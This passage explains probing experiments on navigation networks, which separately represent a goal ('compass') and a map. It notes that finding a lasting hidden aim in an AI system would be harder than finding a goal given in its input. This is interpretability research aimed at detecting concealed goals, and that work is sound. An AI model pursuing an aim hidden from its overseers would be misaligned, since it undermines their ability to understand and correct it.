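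Good performance gives no reason to expect these particular mechanisms. A network that reaches many destinations must distinguish situations that call for different turns, but it could do so with a separate code for every pair of position and destination. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to learn that it represents the goal separately from the map. The separation mattered because the two networks trained on shortest routes had a working compass despite their poor maps. Someone who tested only for a compass might have judged all three networks equally good navigators.

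The goal that the compass represents is also limited, because the destination is part of the network's input and the compass changes with it. A lasting aim pursued across many tasks would not appear in the system's instructions, so researchers would have no list of correct answers for training a probe. They would have to guess the aim, work out what it implies for new situations, and check both the system's choices and the effect of editing the supposed representation. None of the experiments described here attempted this.
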